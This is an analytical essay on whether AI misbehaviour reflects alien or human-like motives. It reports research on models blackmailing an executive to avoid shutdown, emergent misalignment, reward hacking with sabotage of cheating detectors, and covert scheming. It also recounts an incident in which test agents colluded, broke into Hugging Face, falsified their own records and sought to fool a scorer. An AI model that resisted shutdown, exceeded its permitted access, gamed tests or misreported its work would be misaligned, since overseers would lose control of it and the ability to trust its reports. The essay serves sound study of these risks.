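Grok's antisemitic abuse can be explained without an inhuman mind, because Grok learned from the internet. The blackmail is harder to classify, because instrumental convergence predicts it from almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to count grains of sand might blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off. Lying, stealing and self-protection look human because humans also have goals, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI's goal is a human one.

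ChatGPT's flattery probably had a simpler cause. OpenAI traced it partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a mild form of the hospital's problem with its survey. Flattery is a familiar human behaviour, but ChatGPT's appeared because OpenAI had changed what it rewarded.

Some misbehaviour requires neither a human mind nor an alien one, because even a program with no human concepts can exploit flaws in how it is scored. In a comment on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. The reader used the example to deny Yudkowsky credit for predicting such failures, which researchers had noticed before he wrote about them.

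### Can the claim be tested?

Barnett and colleagues also argue that no observation could count against the theory of alien drives. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to play that role. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anybody's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

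The comparison is a little unfair, since we know a great deal about office workers, very few of whom are poisoners, and we have no such record for a new kind of mind. Carlsmith makes a more precise complaint, that people who worry about alignment often treat a chatbot's outburst as a sign that alignment is hard but don't treat the rarity of outbursts as a sign that it is easy.

A simple probability calculation supports him. Suppose one theory gives a 30 per cent chance that a model will do something terrible in a particular kind of test, and a rival theory gives 10 per cent. A terrible result triples the odds in favour of the first theory, and a good result multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78. After one terrible result and ten good ones, the odds are about a quarter of their starting value.

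Yudkowsky and Soares could not dismiss good behaviour on the grounds that both theories predict it equally and still treat the six cases as evidence. If two theories give the same probability of good behaviour, they also give the same probability of bad behaviour. They could more reasonably say that behaviour in unfamiliar situations tells us more than good behaviour in situations that resemble training, which may tell us little. But then good behaviour in unfamiliar situations has to count too, and Carlsmith thinks there has been a fair amount of it.

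Some readers of the Mechanize essay thought the demand for evidence was misplaced. One argued that some dangerous behaviours shouldn't appear until systems are very capable, so their absence now proves little. Another called alien preferences a red herring, because he would also expect a single superintelligent human with selfish aims to pose a high risk of disaster. A third participant replied that this might well be a good argument, but it was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's. Both seem right. The second reader's argument holds even if every failure on the list is humanlike, whereas the book's argument needs at least some sign of the strange drives it predicts.

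Carlsmith found in 2025 that when models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do it for reasons people can follow. They are trying to be helpful or harmless, playing a recognisable character, or finishing the task. Some may also have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

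### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known experiment on the list is "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave each of sixteen models from several developers access to an invented company's email. In the main scenario, they instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

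Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die.

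The models could not pursue their assigned goal once they had been shut down, which may explain some of the blackmail. It doesn't explain why many of them also resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have had the same goal, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did about three quarters of the time. Either the models had some attachment to their own survival, or they were continuing a story whose ending seemed obvious. The scenario, in which an AI discovers an affair hours before its own shutdown, resembles the plot of a thriller, and the researchers had deliberately left the AI few other ways to avoid being replaced.

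Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it thought the scenario was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was only play-acting, although a model playing a character in a thriller would also take the situation seriously. A person would recognise the motive whether or not the model was play-acting. The experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company, where the emails are less dramatic and there is usually someone to ask.

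### Characters that come with bad habits

"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) reports a stranger result, in which training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers took GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics or morals. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The retrained model said that AIs should enslave humans, offered dangerous advice, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests.

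A control model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user had asked for the code for a class on computer security. That model did not turn nasty. The difference therefore came from what supplying the code implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly puts security holes into a beginner's program is probably malicious, and the original model seems to have generalised to the rest of such a person's personality.

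Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this personality inside the network in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern that had grown stronger. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it, a normal model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it, a corrupted model behaved better. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour, which suggests that the original training had been overridden more than erased.

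The model in these experiments becomes an entirely human kind of villain, but not in the way a person would. A programmer who gets into the habit of writing insecure code, even dishonestly, doesn't usually start admiring Goebbels. A person's character rests on years of memories and relationships, and one bad habit seldom overturns it. A language model can apparently switch from one recognisable character to another after a little training on something else. A person would recognise the model's motives but would not have predicted the change, so the experiments are some evidence that models have human-like motives, and also a reason not to rely on those motives staying the same.

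Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learns to cheat by itself. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating.

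The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating by AIs, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear well behaved while hiding what it wanted. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

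When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The same acts were rewarded in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The meaning of the act also mattered, and the model could only have got that meaning from human concepts of permission and dishonesty. This result fits Turner's view that reward is not necessarily what a system comes to want better than it fits the simple picture in which training points an output head at a score.

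But the study also shows the model's objectives changing. The model learned to pursue the appearance of success, and permission didn't stop that. Permission only prevented the model from learning that it was the sort of character who sabotages other people's work.

### Assistants as characters

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic (2026) combine findings like these into a general account in "The Persona Selection Model". During pretraining, a model learns to portray many characters, because predicting a text requires predicting whoever wrote it or appears in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who talk to a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character, and they can often predict its behaviour by asking what such a person would do. It holds that training on flawed code makes the Assistant malicious because malicious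 characters are the ones who write such code, and that a model told that cheating is allowed can learn to cheat without becoming malicious, as a child can learn to play a bully in a school play without becoming one.

They leave open how much of the system this explains. The possibilities range from a network that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own to one in which something has aims and uses the Assistant as a mask, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The experiments on flawed code fit both, because a network with hidden aims could also switch from playing a kind character to playing a violent one. The account explains the way models go wrong better than a theory of alien drives does. Training that makes a model misbehave tends to produce a familiar kind of villain, whereas random inhuman drives would presumably have produced something harder to name.

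This doesn't make the Assistant safe, since human writing contains many tyrants and fanatics, as well as decades of stories in which AIs rebel against their makers. Barnett and colleagues find it reassuring that bad characters are rare among chatbots, as they are among people. But unlike one person's bad character, a fault in a model's character would be in every copy of the model.

In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts the argument that training must produce an AI that seeks power single-mindedly. He thinks its supporters mistake a tidy theory for a description of real models, which in his experience are psychologically more complicated and inherit many human-like motives or personas from pretraining. He still fears that an AI could become dangerous in other ways. It might model itself on the rebellious machines of science fiction,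 or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might also come to believe it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person.

Most of Amodei's examples have human precedents. People have killed for moral ideas, and some have lost touch with reality. The examples therefore support the claim that catastrophe doesn't require an alien mind, provided the AI has enough power. They give less support to any estimate of how likely catastrophe is, because he offers them as possibilities and nobody can count how many such states a model could fall into. His view is also more hopeful than the theory of alien drives, because if the trouble is a bad character, developers can try to give the model a better one.

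### Signs of strangeness

Some behaviour fits no familiar character. In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about its work. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent, though the researchers warned that part of the improvement may have come from the model detecting more often that it was being tested. They also published some of the model's private reasoning, which contains the garbled phrases that Carlsmith found creepy and repeatedly uses words such as "watchers", "overshadow" and "vantage" in unclear senses. "Watchers" often seems to mean whoever might be checking on the model.

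The most likely explanation for hard-to-read AI reasoning is that developers reward the final answer and mostly avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning that leads to it, so nothing keeps the reasoning in good English. A person's shopping list or lecture notes can be just as baffling to a stranger. But a shorthand that develops under reward could drift far from anything people can read, and they might then be unable to tell what aims it describes.

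Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to exotic inputs. Strings of text that nobody would normally write can make a model stop being polite and behave in ways no human would, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a reasonable guide to what a more capable AI would do in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody will be selecting a superintelligence's inputs to confuse it. That is probably true of inputs from outside, but its own search for plans could still produce similarly strange inputs.

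A harmless case shows that models can have tendencies nobody planned. When Anthropic left two copies of Claude Opus 4 to talk to each other without a task, the conversations nearly always drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual bliss, though Anthropic had not trained for this. Some people do talk this way, but few pairs of people would end up doing so almost every time. If this tendency can appear by accident, others can too. The case is perhaps the best current evidence for the sort of unplanned drive that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

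### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real incident so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions and private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

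OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right code for any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the code and fail them for cheating.

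OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have passed by handing in the code. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues, and gained access to private data and much of the company's internal infrastructure.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

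| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main result is that the agents were trying to pass the test. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, but this result is unlikely to be an artefact, because the agents' messages to each other were about the same thing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interpreted the incident as a sign of how aggressively such agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. The reasons are all easy to understand. A student who faces an impossible exam question, and believes the examiner will check his working, might also be tempted to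 break into the office where the marking scheme is kept.

Most students wouldn't do it, though, and the agents mostly did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits an earlier finding in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models which cheat know they are going against what users intend. The agents understood what they were doing but, in Carlsmith's terms, had very little inhibition.

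Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. That figure overstates how willing a typical agent was to join, since most of these agents were exchanging messages because they were already looking for ways to cheat. But it doesn't follow that the rest of the tens of thousands of agents would have refused, as many may never have found the messages.

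The agents also helped one another in ways the test didn't reward. Some took risks that would probably end their own attempts, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent hesitated over what its "gut" told it, then decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Both the sacrifice and the pressure resemble human behaviour. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, so the loyalty may be a trained habit applied where nobody wanted it, and the agents may have picked up the language of honour from human text. This human-like trait made the misbehaviour worse, because agents that cared only about their own scores would have had less reason to share what they found.

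A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, although it had made the break-in possible. The second agent showed the same restraint about manipulating people that Pachocki noticed. People are sometimes inconsistent in this way too, but it is hard to see what principle would forbid the email and allow the break-in.

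Even more oddly, the agents mostly seem to have overlooked the people in charge, whereas a conspirator in a thriller would think about them constantly. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some saw no way to report what they had found, and others treated the group of agents as the proper authority. The agents also put little effort into deceiving people. They tried hard to falsify the records of their own actions, but their reasoning was about the automatic scorer and hardly involved humans.

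These findings call for caution. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, although a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the investigators' report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and the agreed scope excluded how its behaviour arose in training and whether it would have done worse things in other circumstances. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that this method would fail completely if the models were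 scheming together.

Even so, the outcome doesn't seem to have required alien motives. An ordinary aim, a false belief about the scorer, great persistence, weak scruples and many similar agents were enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. There are hardly any public answers yet to the second question.

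### From current systems to much stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of this kind of evidence can settle the matter, because it comes from AIs too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In their view, once an AI is strong enough to do these things, any method of alignment has to work the first time. They compare AIs to young dragons that people hope to enslave. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they will one day act together to kill their masters.

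Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about raising dragons, whereas developers have made language models much more controllable by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They also doubt that AIs will go suddenly from being easy to switch off to being able to take over the world. Microsoft can't easily be switched off, but it can't take over the world either, and AIs will presumably pass through a similar range of power in which people can still correct mistakes. One reader replied that our ancestors were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, and then rather suddenly did.

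The Hugging Face attack fits the intermediate range Barnett and colleagues describe. The agents were strong enough to do real damage, but people stopped them, and OpenAI can learn from the attack. Whether the lesson applies to later models depends on its cause. If the cause was weak scruples, developers can test the next model for stronger ones, but a model that has learned to recognise tests may appear to have improved when it hasn't, as Apollo Research and OpenAI feared with o3.

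The failures also look familiar partly because of selection. Investigators find what they know how to look for, and an AI analyst asked for an agent's reasons will tend to give ones that make sense to people. A motive with no human name could easily be classed as "seeing what they could find". Strange motives may also have no effect until an AI has unusual options. With few options, an AI with slightly strange drives would often act the same as one with human drives, in which case the record so far is only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

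This uncertainty also limits what optimists can claim. A human-like character that behaves well as an assistant has not yet been tested with the kind of power that has corrupted many people, and more training by reward may weaken the character the AI learned from text. The pessimists' claim that an AI's real motives will appear later doesn't help their case unless they can say what they expect to see before then.

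Researchers could usefully look for an AI that has finished its task and uses spare resources for something that neither its instructions nor any familiar character would explain. The Hugging Face agents never reached that point. Early on 12 July, while they were still looking for a way to pass the test, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.
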